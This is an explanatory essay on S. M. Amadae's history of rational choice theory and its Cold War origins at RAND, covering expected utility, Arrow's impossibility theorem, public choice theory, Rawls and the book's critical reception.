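# S. M. Amadae's "Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy": RAND, the Cold War and rational choice theory

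## What does the book argue, and what was RAND's part in it?

*Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) is a history of rational choice theory by S. M. Amadae, a political theorist and historian of ideas. Rational choice theories model people as having consistent preferences over outcomes and choosing whatever best satisfies them. Economists use these theories to explain prices, political scientists to explain votes and coalitions, and some philosophers to justify principles of justice. Amadae traces the approach to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, which worked mainly for the United States Air Force in the early Cold War. In her subtitle, *The Cold War Origins of Rational Choice Liberalism*, "rational choice liberalism" means a defence of markets and democracy based on this approach.

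Amadae begins in the 1940s, when many intellectuals doubted that liberal democracy could hold its own against Marxism. Her prologue is about Joseph Schumpeter, Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper, all born in Austria-Hungary, who addressed that doubt during the Second World War. Half a century later the doubt had largely gone, and Western liberalism was "resting on a new base fortified by rational choice liberalism" (p. 23, quoted in Coulter's 2004 review of *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy*). Amadae argues that rational choice theory, which grew out of RAND's attempt to make a science of military and policy decisions, supplied that base and gave capitalist democracy an answer to its Marxist critics. She also worries that the same ideas may now be undermining the individual liberty their creators meant to defend.

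The book has four parts. Part I is a single chapter on RAND and the decision-making methods its staff carried into government. Part II has chapters on Kenneth Arrow, on James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, and on William Riker, followed by one on how well their theories fit democratic practice. In Part III, Amadae looks for what was new in rational choice theory by going back to Adam Smith and to marginalist economics, the late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century study of how to allocate scarce means within a budget. Part IV covers 1970 to 2000. The American Political Science Association's section on politics and history gave the book its J. David Greenstone award in 2004.

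### Consistent preferences and expected utility

Nothing in rational choice theory itself is obviously capitalist. Crooked Timber's *Marxists and rational choice* (2010), a post on an academic blog, even recommends it to Marxists as a way to work out which individual choices lie behind their large claims about society. Amadae therefore has to explain how a formal theory came to serve one side of a political argument.

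Its central quantity is expected utility, the value of an option once the chooser has allowed for uncertainty. To find it, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up:

EU = Σ pᵢ × uᵢ

Suppose a relief official has one truck of vaccine to deliver. If she sends it by the valley road, most of the vaccine is certain to get through (utility 0.6). If she sends it by the mountain road, there is a 70% chance that all of it gets through (utility 1) and a 30% chance that all of it is lost (utility 0). The valley road has an expected utility of 0.6, and the mountain road has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so an official who maximizes expected utility takes the mountain road. If she had assigned partial delivery a utility of 0.8, she would have taken the valley road.

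Everything therefore depends on where a number like 0.6 comes from. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which Foka-Kavalieraki (2025), in *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, treats as the landmark of this tradition. They assumed only that a person can compare lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, and that the comparisons obey certain axioms. In the form that textbooks now use there are four:

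- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that yields A with probability p (above zero) and C otherwise to one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C may be.

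Given these axioms, one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The assignment is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale. So the 0.6 reflects the official's own preferences. She is indifferent between a sure partial delivery and a lottery with a 60% chance of full delivery and a 40% chance of none. Given that indifference, the axioms require her to prefer the lottery if the chance of full delivery rises to 70%.

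The theorem is about consistency. It does not prescribe what people should want or require them to be selfish; the official in the example wants only to see people vaccinated. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, later made the same point, quoted by Foka-Kavalieraki, that preferences may be "selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". The theorem also does not show that real people obey the axioms, which has to be tested by experiment.

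Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed these numbers for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To analyse a game, you have to know what each outcome is worth to each player. This requirement caused a good deal of trouble at RAND, where the players were countries rather than two people at a card table.

### RAND and systems analysis

RAND, short for "research and development", was the idea of General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces during the war. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, gives an independent history that confirms Amadae's main dates. Arnold planned the project in October 1945 with Donald Douglas of the Douglas Aircraft Company and several engineers. By March 1946 it was running as a separate division of Douglas under an Army Air Forces contract, and its first formal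 study, which took less than a month, was a 324-page design for an artificial satellite. Housing the Air Force's privileged adviser soon became a problem for Douglas, because it created an apparent conflict of interest whenever the company sought Air Force orders. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it a large interest-free loan and backed its credit with commercial lenders, while the Air Force remained its principal funder until 1962.

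Much of RAND's early work was engineering. In the first half of 1949 the missiles department received 29% of the research budget, the same share as mathematics, social science and economics combined. But those three smaller departments are the ones that matter for the history of rational choice theory. They grew out of a single Evaluation of Military Worth Section, whose staff hoped to develop a general measure of military value and, with it, a complete "science of warfare".

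Game theory looked like the right mathematics for such a science. Von Neumann advised RAND from the beginning, and Hounshell calls it unquestionably the leading centre for the field between 1946 and 1962. John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Arrow all did research on games there or with its support. A single nuclear exchange between two enemies also seemed to match the theory's simplest case, a two-person zero-sum game played once, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But real conflicts run through many moves, the players learn as they go, new players join, and both sides can lose. RAND's mathematicians could not put all this into a tractable form, and Charles Hitch, who headed the Economics Department, concluded, "For our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing."

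The core of RAND's work was systems analysis, a method of comparing whole weapons systems or policies. An analyst fixes an objective, lists the systems that might achieve it, models what each would cost and accomplish, and recommends the one with the best return. Mathematicians had done similar work, called operations research, during the Second World War, but only for problems whose conditions stayed fixed. To deal with larger and changing systems, RAND's researchers developed new optimization techniques, including George Dantzig's work on linear programming and Richard Bellman's on dynamic programming.

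The first large systems analysis failed. Edwin Paxson and his team compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs for an attack on the Soviet Union, looking for the most damage per dollar in a single strike. They concluded that a very large fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type would do best. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots who wanted a far more advanced aircraft, hated the idea. The team had also ignored how little fissile material the United States then had for bombs. A second broad study, on air defence, also failed.

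The underlying difficulty, which RAND's staff called the "specification problem", was deciding what the analyst should maximize and whether optimization was possible at all under the uncertainty of a nuclear war. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory didn't settle what to maximize, because it took a chooser's preferences as given, and an air force has no settled set of preferences that an analyst can look up. Hitch's economists avoided the problem by taking on narrower questions, an approach he called "suboptimization", and more restricted studies, such as one on where to base bombers, made RAND's reputation. Some of their colleagues remained unconvinced. Burton Klein, who led a set of case studies on how weapons are developed, argued in *Fortune* in 1958 that military research suffered from too much central control, because technological progress is too unpredictable to plan in detail.

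### Into the Pentagon and civilian government

In 1960 Hitch and Roland McKean published the basic text on the narrower method, *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*. Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense the following year, made Hitch his comptroller and hired several other RAND researchers. They brought program budgeting, which groups spending by purpose so that officials can compare a missile and a bomber as two ways of doing the same job, even when different services own them. Hounshell notes that RAND's economists had devised the methods for the Air Force, which had rejected them. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that the result recast national security problems as economic ones when they are really political.

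In *Arrow's impossibility theorem and the national security state*, Amadae (2005) retells a case from her book that shows how much authority the new methods could give a civilian defense secretary. In the TFX decision, McNamara chose a single fighter aircraft for both the Navy and the Air Force, over the unanimous opposition of the joint chiefs of staff. On Amadae's account, he relied on a back-of-the-envelope calculation rather than the systems analysis he was supposedly using. He judged this calculation superior to 27,000 hours of work by Air Force cost analysts, and the project turned out badly. The episode also counts against treating RAND and the generals as a single bloc, since Amadae describes RAND's alumni and the career officers as opposing factions.

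In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told civilian federal agencies to adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system, and in 1966 RAND's managers decided to diversify beyond defence. Quade (1969), in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, a RAND publication, argued that the systems approach needed reform before it could be useful in government. Analysts would have to adapt it to decentralized authority and politics, and accept rougher models, including repeated questionnaires that refine a group's opinions. New schools of public policy trained people for this work. The University of California, Berkeley, opened one in 1969, and RAND started its own graduate institute in 1970.

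### The purposes of the new theory, and its central figures

Amadae assigns the new theory three purposes (pp. 12–13), which Foka-Kavalieraki restates. The first was to create a science of military strategy that would help leaders make better decisions. The second was to give the American government a "decision technology" for domestic use that would overcome the limits of classical liberal democracy, including majority rule. The third was to secure the "philosophical basis of free world institutions" against "idealist, collectivist, and authoritarian social theories". Foka-Kavalieraki describes the domestic technology as a means of "social control", but does not present those words as a quotation from Amadae. In the later *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) counts game theory, operations research and systems analysis among the decision technologies.

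The military purpose is well documented, since RAND's founders said openly that they wanted a science of warfare. The methods also clearly reached domestic government. An intention to bypass majority rule is a much stronger claim, and the spread of a budgeting system is not enough to establish it. Amadae herself asked for more evidence than that in 2005, when the historian of economics Philip Mirowski brought a similar charge against operations researchers. She replied that he would need evidence that they had sought to control society's ends, and not only the means to ends that citizens had already chosen democratically.

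A central claim of Amadae's book is that rational choice theory grew out of RAND's work. RAND did not invent the theory; von Neumann and Morgenstern published their axioms two years before Project RAND began work. The claim is better supported as an account of where researchers developed the theory and how it spread. RAND's staff liked to call the place "a university without students". Its departments resembled university departments, its researchers published much of their unclassified work openly, and many moved back and forth between Santa Monica and the leading campuses.

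Arrow is the clearest example. He spent the summer of 1948 at RAND, where Olaf Helmer, a philosopher by training, told him he was bothered by the application of game theory to the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Countries are not people, and Helmer wondered in what sense they have utility functions. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him to write it up. Arrow's RAND memorandum of July 1949 became his doctoral dissertation and then, in 1951, the book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. It contains his proof that no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few modest conditions at once. Two years after her book, Amadae argued that Arrow would not have produced the theorem without RAND's assignment, but that older work on voting and welfare had anticipated much of it.

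According to Coulter, the book's other main figures also had connections with RAND, though less formative ones. Buchanan and Tullock analysed voters and officials as self-interested choosers, and Riker set out to explain politics with formal models of individual choice. They need not have been working to a common plan. In a comment that Amadae prints on her website, Buchanan welcomes her integration of his ideas into a "more comprehensive vision that was never a part of my intent". The book discusses other theorists more briefly, and Engerman, in his review, names Mancur Olson, John Harsanyi, John Rawls and Amartya Sen among them.

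Thomas Schelling is missing from that list and has no chapter, which may surprise readers who know RAND through nuclear strategy. Schelling, an economist, wrote for RAND on the fear of surprise attack in 1958, published *The Strategy of Conflict* two years later, and became one of the most influential theorists of deterrence. In *Publications*, Amadae lists a 2017 lecture on his work. The 2003 book gives its central chapters to men who wrote about voting, constitutions and coalitions, and Amadae has to find her new philosophical basis for the "free world" in their work.

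## How did a theory of choice become a defence of capitalist democracy?

Kenneth Arrow answered Olaf Helmer's question about the utility functions of countries with the economist Abram Bergson's "social welfare function". This function, W(U₁, …, Uₙ), takes the utility of each member of a society and returns a single figure for the whole. But Arrow told Kelly (1987), in *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*, that he had never liked utility numbers. When he wrote up his answer, he therefore started from people's rankings of the alternatives and tried to combine them by majority vote. He expected trouble because, in an abandoned dissertation on investment, he had assumed that a firm's shareholders would vote on what to do and found that their majority preferences could be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

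Three voters and three options are enough to produce the circle:

- Voter 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Voter 2 ranks B over C over A.
- Voter 3 ranks C over A over B.

A beats B by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of 2 and 3. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent ranking, even though each voter has one. The Marquis de Condorcet had published this paradox in 1785.

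Amadae wrote in 2005 that RAND assigned Arrow to formulate a utility function for the whole Soviet Union. Arrow's own account is looser, and RAND's obituary of him (2017) likewise traces the dissertation to conversations there. He worked out the full exposition over the following year at the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute in Chicago. *The emergence of social choice at the Cowles Commission, 1948-1952* (Dimand, 2023) also sets the story there.

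### What Arrow proved

Arrow's advance was to stop testing voting rules one at a time. He listed conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, and then asked which rules met them all. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule has to work whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
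- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences the collective ranking follows whatever the others want.

With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Independence is the least obvious condition. Suppose five voters each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins with seven points to A's six. If the last two switch to ranking B over A over C, A wins by eight points to seven. No voter has changed their ranking of A against B, yet the collective order of the two has reversed. Arrow's condition excludes rules that allow this.

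The proof is short. A group is decisive over a pair of options if it gets its way on that pair even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose Dana is decisive for A over B, and ranks A over B over C, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. The collective ranking must put A above B, because of Dana, and B above C, because everyone agrees on that, so it must put A above C. But the others may have ranked A and C in any order, so by independence Dana is also decisive for A over C. Repeating this step shows that she is decisive over every pair.

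Some such person must exist. By unanimity, the whole society is a decisive group. Suppose any decisive group is split in two, and the first part has voter 1's ranking from the cycle above, the second part voter 2's, and everyone outside the group voter 3's. The whole group prefers B to C, so B must rank above C in the social ranking. If A also ranks above C, the first part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers A to C. If it does not, B must rank above A, and the second part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers B to A. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and the splitting can be repeated until one person is left. Arrow told Kelly that he had expected to find a rule with different dictators for different pairs of options, but realised one night that dictatorship "sort of propagates itself".

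### The step from the theorem to politics

The theorem itself is mathematics about rules for combining rankings, but Amadae presents it as supporting liberalism and undermining communism, totalitarianism and idealist democracy, the view that a people has a common will beyond its members' separate wants (p. 87). Coulter quotes a later passage in which Arrow provides "a platform for American capitalist democracy" (p. 99). The reasoning is that if nobody can derive a collective good from individual preferences, a planner who claims to serve that good has no scientific basis for the claim.

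This works against a planner who accepts Arrow's starting point, but much less well against the other opponents. Arrow excludes dictatorship by assumption, and a dictator's ranking would satisfy all the remaining conditions, so the theorem gives a totalitarian no reason to change his mind. An idealist or a Marxist can reply that Arrow is wrong to start from people's stated preferences, because their real interests differ from them. Arrow told Kelly that idealism was the only coherent account he could find of why a society ought to have a collective ranking at all, although he did not find it very acceptable.

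Peter Stone objected in a 2004 review of the book that axioms need defending. Anyone who wants to draw a political conclusion from Arrow's theorem has to show that democracy requires each of its conditions. Arrow would have agreed, since he called the conditions "value judgments". Several are open to dispute. For example, Arrow allowed only rankings as inputs because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, but Amartya Sen later showed that more ways of combining preferences become possible if one can compare how much people gain or lose.

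Stone also objected that social choice theory does not model behaviour. Arrow's theorem contains no assumption about how people vote, bargain or pursue their interests. It therefore cannot support a picture of citizens as calculating individuals, and it is hard to group with the theories of Buchanan, Tullock and Riker, which do try to explain how people behave.

Not everyone at first saw Arrow's result as a Cold War weapon. When he presented it to the Econometric Society, the economist David McCord Wright complained that Arrow had left freedom out of the values at stake. Arrow later heard that Wright had left calling him and the session's chairman communists. Arrow was hopeful about democratic socialism and did not think democracy depended on private property.

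Two years after the book, Amadae drew a much narrower political conclusion, that the original version of Arrow's theorem could not support markets, or military planning, over voting. Arrow had always held that the theorem applied to markets as much as to elections, and had written that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice". The pro-market reading came from Buchanan, who argued in a 1954 article that there is no meaningful public interest, and that markets escape the theorem because they were never meant to serve one. He saw their merit as protecting individual choice. In 1993 Charles Rowley, another public choice theorist, wrote that Arrow had given "incontrovertible support" to the market process.

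Buchanan exempts markets from having to produce a consistent collective ranking, but the same exemption can apply to elections. Someone who values voting for other reasons, such as peaceful changes of government, need not demand such a ranking from voters. A preference for markets over elections therefore needs a justification other than Arrow's proof.

### Buchanan and Tullock on consent

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what political rules a self-interested person would agree to before knowing which side of future disputes he would be on. Requiring more votes for a decision reduces the danger that others will impose something he dislikes, and requiring unanimity removes it. But reaching agreement then takes more time and bargaining, and this burden grows steeply as each remaining voter gains the power to hold out.

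Suppose 100 landowners are choosing how many votes a drainage scheme will need before all of them must pay for it. For one owner, the yearly costs might look like this:

| Votes required | Schemes he opposes | Reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | $900 | $20 | $920 |
| 51 | $300 | $100 | $400 |
| 70 | $120 | $200 | $320 |
| 100 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

He would choose the 70-vote rule from these four. A bare majority has no special standing in this theory because the best threshold depends on how much harm a decision can do. Unanimity still matters for choosing the rules themselves. Buchanan and Tullock recognized no public interest apart from the interests of individuals, so the only sure sign that a constitution benefits everyone is that everyone would accept it.

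Coulter thinks Buchanan and Tullock defended democracy more plainly than Arrow did. Their defence treats government as something like a contract between traders. Amadae finds in it "an unremitting commitment to methodological individualism" (p. 137), the rule that one must explain social facts by the choices of individuals. It also gives reasons to restrict what majorities may do. If officials and voters pursue their own interests, public decisions can go as wrong as private ones, and requiring a larger majority offers protection. But a rule that makes change difficult also favours whoever benefits from existing arrangements. Coulter adds that Buchanan's political convictions came before the mathematics, and that he built his method to support them.

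### Riker's coalitions and the will of the people

William Riker brought the approach into political science under the name "positive political theory". In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) he treated politics as a contest in which the winners gain what the losers lose. He predicted that players who fully understood the situation would form coalitions just large enough to win. For example, if a legislature of 101 members is dividing $5.1 million among the districts of the winning side, a coalition of 51 gets $100,000 for each district. A coalition of 68 gets $75,000 for each, so its members have a reason to expel the 17 they do not need. Real coalitions are often larger than necessary, which Riker could partly explain by uncertainty about who would stay loyal. But the prediction is also weaker wherever politics creates benefits that everyone can share.

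Riker also did much to bring Arrow's theorem into political science. The Cato Institute's *populist political choices are meaningless* credits him with leading political scientists to Arrow's book, and notes that he was president of the Public Choice Society in 1966. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) he concluded that democracy could not mean carrying out the will of the people. The three-voter cycle illustrates his concern, because the chair can obtain any result by choosing the order of votes. If A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins. Riker still accepted liberal democracy, whose main virtue, in his view, is that voters can remove their rulers.

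How much this matters depends on how often such cycles occur. They disappear if, for example, the options lie on a line from left to right and each voter prefers whichever is nearer to his position. Arrow had proved a result of this kind before he went to RAND, but then found that the economist Duncan Black had just published it. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie examined every serious historical example of cycling, including Riker's claim that political manipulation of this sort had led to the American Civil War. He found almost all of them mistaken. The theorem still holds, but Riker needed the examples to show that actual elections are arbitrary, and Mackie's findings remove most of that support.

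### Olson and the one-cent vote

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) was awkward for both Marxists and liberals. Suppose 10,000 farmers could fund a lobbying campaign that brings the group four dollars for every dollar spent. If each gives $50, each receives $200. But one farmer's $50 adds only $200 to the group's total, and his share of that is two cents. Each farmer therefore does better to keep his money and let the others pay. Olson concluded that large groups will not organize for a shared interest unless they can compel their members to contribute or offer them something that non-members cannot get.

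He used this against Marx's theory of class. A worker who would gain from a revolution still has little reason to risk his life for it, since he will share the benefits if others succeed. Rational choice theory thus gives capitalism an answer to its Marxist critics, but the same argument applies to the ordinary work of a democracy.

Voting is the clearest case. The standard calculation compares the cost of voting, C, with the benefit of getting the preferred result, B, multiplied by the probability p that a single vote will decide it:

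pB − C

If the result is worth $10,000 to the voter and her chance of deciding it is one in a million, the expected benefit of her vote, pB, is one cent. If the trip to the polling station costs her $5 in time and bus fare, she loses $4.99 by voting. To break even, she would need a result worth $5 million or a one in 2,000 chance of deciding it. She loses even more if she studies the candidates' programmes, because that takes more time and her vote is still worth a cent.

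A theory offered in defence of democracy thus makes voting, democracy's central act, look like a mistake. Millions of people vote anyway, and Coulter singles out this failure when he describes Amadae's chapter on how well the theories fit political practice. In 1968 Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which lets the theory account for voting. But unless researchers can measure D separately, the revised theory amounts to little more than the claim that people vote because they want to.

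A better reply is to drop the assumption of self-interest. If the voter believes that the right result would be worth $100 to each of a million fellow citizens, and she cares about their gains as much as her own, B is $100 million and pB is $100, so she should vote. Expected utility theory allows for this concern for others. The one-cent figure comes from combining the theory with a narrow view of motives that is common in public choice theory.

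### The break with Adam Smith and the marginalists

Buchanan thought he was continuing the tradition of Adam Smith, and Amadae devotes much of Part III to arguing that he was not. In Smith's account, people pursue their own interest but can also act from justice and beneficence. They judge their conduct as an "impartial spectator" would, an imagined observer with no stake in the matter (p. 215). If Amadae is right, rational choice liberals cannot simply cite Smith in support of their own account of human nature.

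Her contrast with marginalist economics is more technical, and she restated it in Amadae (2017), an essay in *Economics imperialism reconsidered*. The marginalist consumer has a limited budget and must give up some wine to get more bread. Each further loaf is worth less to him than the last, and he trades one good against the other at market prices. Lionel Robbins's well-known definition of economics confined the subject to such scarce means, and he insisted that money could never be an end. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's chooser instead ranks outcomes. These may be sums of money, but they may also be war and peace, or the victory of one candidate over another, and the ranking doesn't require a budget or prices.

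Game theory developed mostly outside economics, and Amadae dates economists' general acceptance of it to the late 1970s and 1980s, after strategists and political scientists had already adopted it. On this view, the familiar complaint that economists have colonized the other social sciences reverses the history, and calling game theory's spread "economics imperialism" gives it a respectability that Smith and the marginalists earned for different work.

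As Amadae points out, Arrow accepted that ranking social outcomes differs from maximizing under a budget constraint, but his recollections also show how much the two had in common. He learned to think of preferences as rankings in Harold Hotelling's course on mathematical economics at Columbia, and practised by rewriting the theory of the consumer in those terms, well before he met game theory at RAND. Coulter, too, takes the marginalism chapter to show the roots of the rational choice theorists' view of people, which they then extended to more complex motives. In a passage that Amadae quoted in 2005, Philip Mirowski likewise described rational choice as a politics just as static as the economics of Léon Walras, a founder of marginalism. Rational choice theory therefore breaks with marginalism most clearly in what it covers and how it treats risk and strategy, and less clearly in the idea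 of a consistent ranking.

Amadae also wrote in 2017 that game theory leaves no room for solidarity or selfless charity. That is true of many applications of game theory, but not of its axioms.

### Rawls's withdrawal

John Rawls, the best-known philosopher of egalitarian liberalism, took part in the early meetings of rational choice theorists, and Coulter notes that he presented some of his first work on justice to them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents or position in it. His question resembles the one Buchanan and Tullock asked about constitutions, and Rawls described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice.

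Rawls's answer already fit that description poorly. Suppose half the people in one society have an income of 10 and half have 100, while in another society half have 30 and half have 50. Someone who had an equal chance of being anyone and wanted only to maximize expected income would choose the first, where the average is 55 rather than 40. Rawls argued that people choosing once, for life, with no basis for assigning probabilities, should compare the worst positions and choose the second. John Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist, replied that a rational chooser would treat every position as equally likely and maximize average utility. That rule might still favour the second society if people were averse enough to poverty, but it gives the worst-off no general priority.

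In 1985 Rawls said it had been an error, and a very misleading one, to describe the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. He now held that the choice behind the veil of ignorance only worked out what follows from the prior idea that citizens are free and equal and owe one another fair terms of cooperation. He called that idea "the reasonable" and no longer thought anyone could derive it from rational choice alone.

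## Do historians and social scientists accept the account?

Reviewers have mostly admired Amadae's book as a history and doubted its largest claims. It won the Greenstone award, and Philip Mirowski judged in 2005 that it was the first scholarly history of its subject. Engerman, in *Business History Review*, praised Amadae's deep reading and noted that she had interviewed several of the book's main figures. Frank Annunziata called it "an exemplary study" in the *Journal of American History*, and Richard Tuck wrote a seven-page essay on it, *The Rise of Rational Choice* (2005), for the *European Journal of Sociology*. In 2025 Foka-Kavalieraki, who disputes part of the story, still described it and Amadae's second book, *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), as the most important work in the field.

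Coulter's review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* was more mixed. He wrote that "this is the book to read" for anyone who wants this intellectual history, but that "too much is claimed". Amadae reprints only the first remark on her website.

### Marxism and support for democracy

Amadae presents rational choice theory as the answer to Marxist critics of capitalist democracy. Peter Stone replied in his 2004 review that the answer came from the collapse of the Soviet Union. Coulter found little effect of the theory either outside or inside the universities. He credited the defence of liberal democracy outside them to the popular rhetoric of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, and to writers and activists who made no use of rational choice theory. He accepted that the theory had strengthened some scholars' belief in liberal democracy, but Amadae does not ask how many. He conceded that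 nobody may be able to collect the figures, and suggested that the answer might be "not many".

Evidence that rational choice theory converted people to capitalism would support the account. Buchanan doesn't provide any, because he held his convictions before he adopted the method. The analytical Marxists of the 1980s come closer. The economist John Roemer rebuilt Marx's account of exploitation with the tools of mathematical economics and dropped the labour theory of value. Jon Elster, a political theorist, insisted that Marxists should explain class struggle through the choices of individuals. These were real changes in what Marxists were prepared to defend. But Roemer remained a socialist and later designed a form of market socialism, so the theory changed his arguments without converting him to capitalism.

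Some of this criticism is aimed at a stronger claim than Amadae needs. In the sentence that Coulter takes as her thesis, which puts Western liberalism on a "new base", Amadae describes how scholars now justify liberalism. She does not claim there that the new justification caused liberalism's victory. Her evidence supports the weaker claim well, because books, archives and interviews can show what Arrow, Buchanan and Riker argued and which institutions supported them. To establish whom their arguments persuaded, a historian would need other records, such as changes in what universities taught or the recollections of people who changed their minds.

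In a friendly comment on the book, Buchanan does not dispute the larger pattern that Amadae finds in his work, but he denies having planned it. He observes that work "from separately pursued paths of scientific inquiry" often has a coherence that only an outsider can see. His point does not undermine a history of consequences, since people working separately can end up building a common defence of markets and elections, but it does mean that Amadae cannot infer a purpose from the pattern alone.

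### RAND's share in the theory's rise

Mirowski's main complaint was that the book never explains why rational choice theory arose when and where it did. Engerman also leaves open how RAND influenced these scholars, calling it a "lurking influence" that "presumably" did much to shape their political views.

In *Machine Dreams* (2002), Mirowski traced much of postwar American economics to operations research done during the Second World War on problems such as how to hunt submarines. The armed forces kept funding such research after 1945. He argues that the economists who took part came to see people as information processors, much like the computers then being built. His explanation therefore centers on military patronage and computers, whereas Amadae gives more weight to the crisis of confidence in liberal democracy.

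Paul Erickson's history *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015) supports the wartime starting point. As Weintraub (2016) recounts it in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, the link between utility theory and bombing began with the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime body directed by the mathematician Warren Weaver. Weaver wanted an index of everything an operation gained and lost, which he called "military worth". In 1945 he encouraged his readers to study von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. The founders of RAND organized it along similar lines and used Weaver's term for one of its first sections.

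RAND was also only one of several patrons. At the Office of Naval Research, Mina Rees brought in Albert Tucker, whose Princeton seminar trained Nash, Shapley and others. George Dantzig formulated linear programming in 1947 while working for the Air Force, before he joined RAND. From 1953, Ford Foundation grants put game theorists in touch with social scientists at several universities, especially Chicago and Michigan. By the 1960s, RAND's interest had moved from games to systems analysis. Cold War patronage therefore explains the theory's growth well, but there is less support for the idea that RAND was indispensable. Amadae's evidence is strongest for particular works, above all Arrow's theorem, which began with Helmer's question.

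Thomas Schelling, one of the 23 economists, philosophers and other social scientists interviewed in Herfeld's *Conversations on Rational Choice* (2026), went further than any of the reviewers. He denied that game theory had ever influenced political decisions or strategic thinking in the postwar United States. Coming from Schelling, this carries weight, and it agrees with Charles Hitch's disappointment at what game theory had done for RAND. But the denial covers only game theory, so it doesn't contradict Amadae's account of systems analysis and program budgeting, which McNamara brought into the Pentagon.

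Recollections also call for caution. Weintraub complains that interviews with famous economists "crowd out serious historical research", a warning that applies to both Schelling's denial and Amadae's own interviews. Documents from the period can mislead too. At the Hudson Institute, the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleagues analysed nuclear crises as games of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Their case studies show how some strategists described a crisis, but they are not evidence that President Kennedy reasoned this way over Cuba in 1962.

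### Military money and research findings

Historians also disagree about whether military funding shaped what researchers found, both at RAND and well beyond it. In a blog post, *Critically Rethinking Cold War Social Science*, the historian Stuart Schrader writes that some of his colleagues reject the term "Cold War social science" because it assumes that the conflict with the Soviet Union determined the research, which they think a historian should have to prove. They cite recent archival work that finds little correspondence between who paid for a study and what it concluded. A related argument is that the government cared more about supporting value-free inquiry, which suited America's image of itself, than about getting particular results.

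Audra Wolfe, a historian of science, keeps the term, arguing that political leaders of the time credited science and social science with "nearly superhuman" powers. She thinks the dispute is partly about the present, and about how far individual scholars were to blame for work that served American defence and intelligence. Schrader keeps the term because he thinks historians should look at the methods that researchers shared, even when their conclusions differed. One was the belief that a detached observer can discover laws of social life that hold at any time and place. This belief spread while the state was funding much of the research, but Schrader does not think funding alone explains its appeal. Following the sociologist George Steinmetz, he argues that such laws seemed plausible in an economy of mass production, rising wages and increasingly uniform consumption.

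Funding can direct researchers' attention to a problem without determining what they conclude. Arrow's theorem fits this view better than the view that funders buy conclusions. RAND supplied the question, but Arrow's answer was inconvenient for analysts who needed a utility function for a whole country.

However, RAND did suppress at least one conclusion. In 1963 Ronald Coase, an economist known for his work on the costs of making and enforcing bargains, prepared a report for RAND on allocating radio frequencies. He proposed that the government auction broadcasting rights rather than have the Federal Communications Commission assign them. According to Foka-Kavalieraki, who relies on research by Robert Van Horn and Matthias Klaes, people at RAND thought the report would damage the organization's interests, and it remained unpublished for about three decades. One report does not establish a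 general practice, but it shows that a sponsor could keep findings from the public to protect its interests. Foka-Kavalieraki uses the episode mainly as evidence that RAND and the free-market economists of Chicago belonged to different traditions.

### A separate Chicago tradition

According to Foka-Kavalieraki, the tradition Amadae describes began at Princeton with von Neumann and Morgenstern and developed at RAND, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Its members reasoned from axioms, worked with psychologists and mathematicians as well as economists, and received generous government funding. They wanted to improve decisions made from above, which Foka-Kavalieraki calls decision-making as control.

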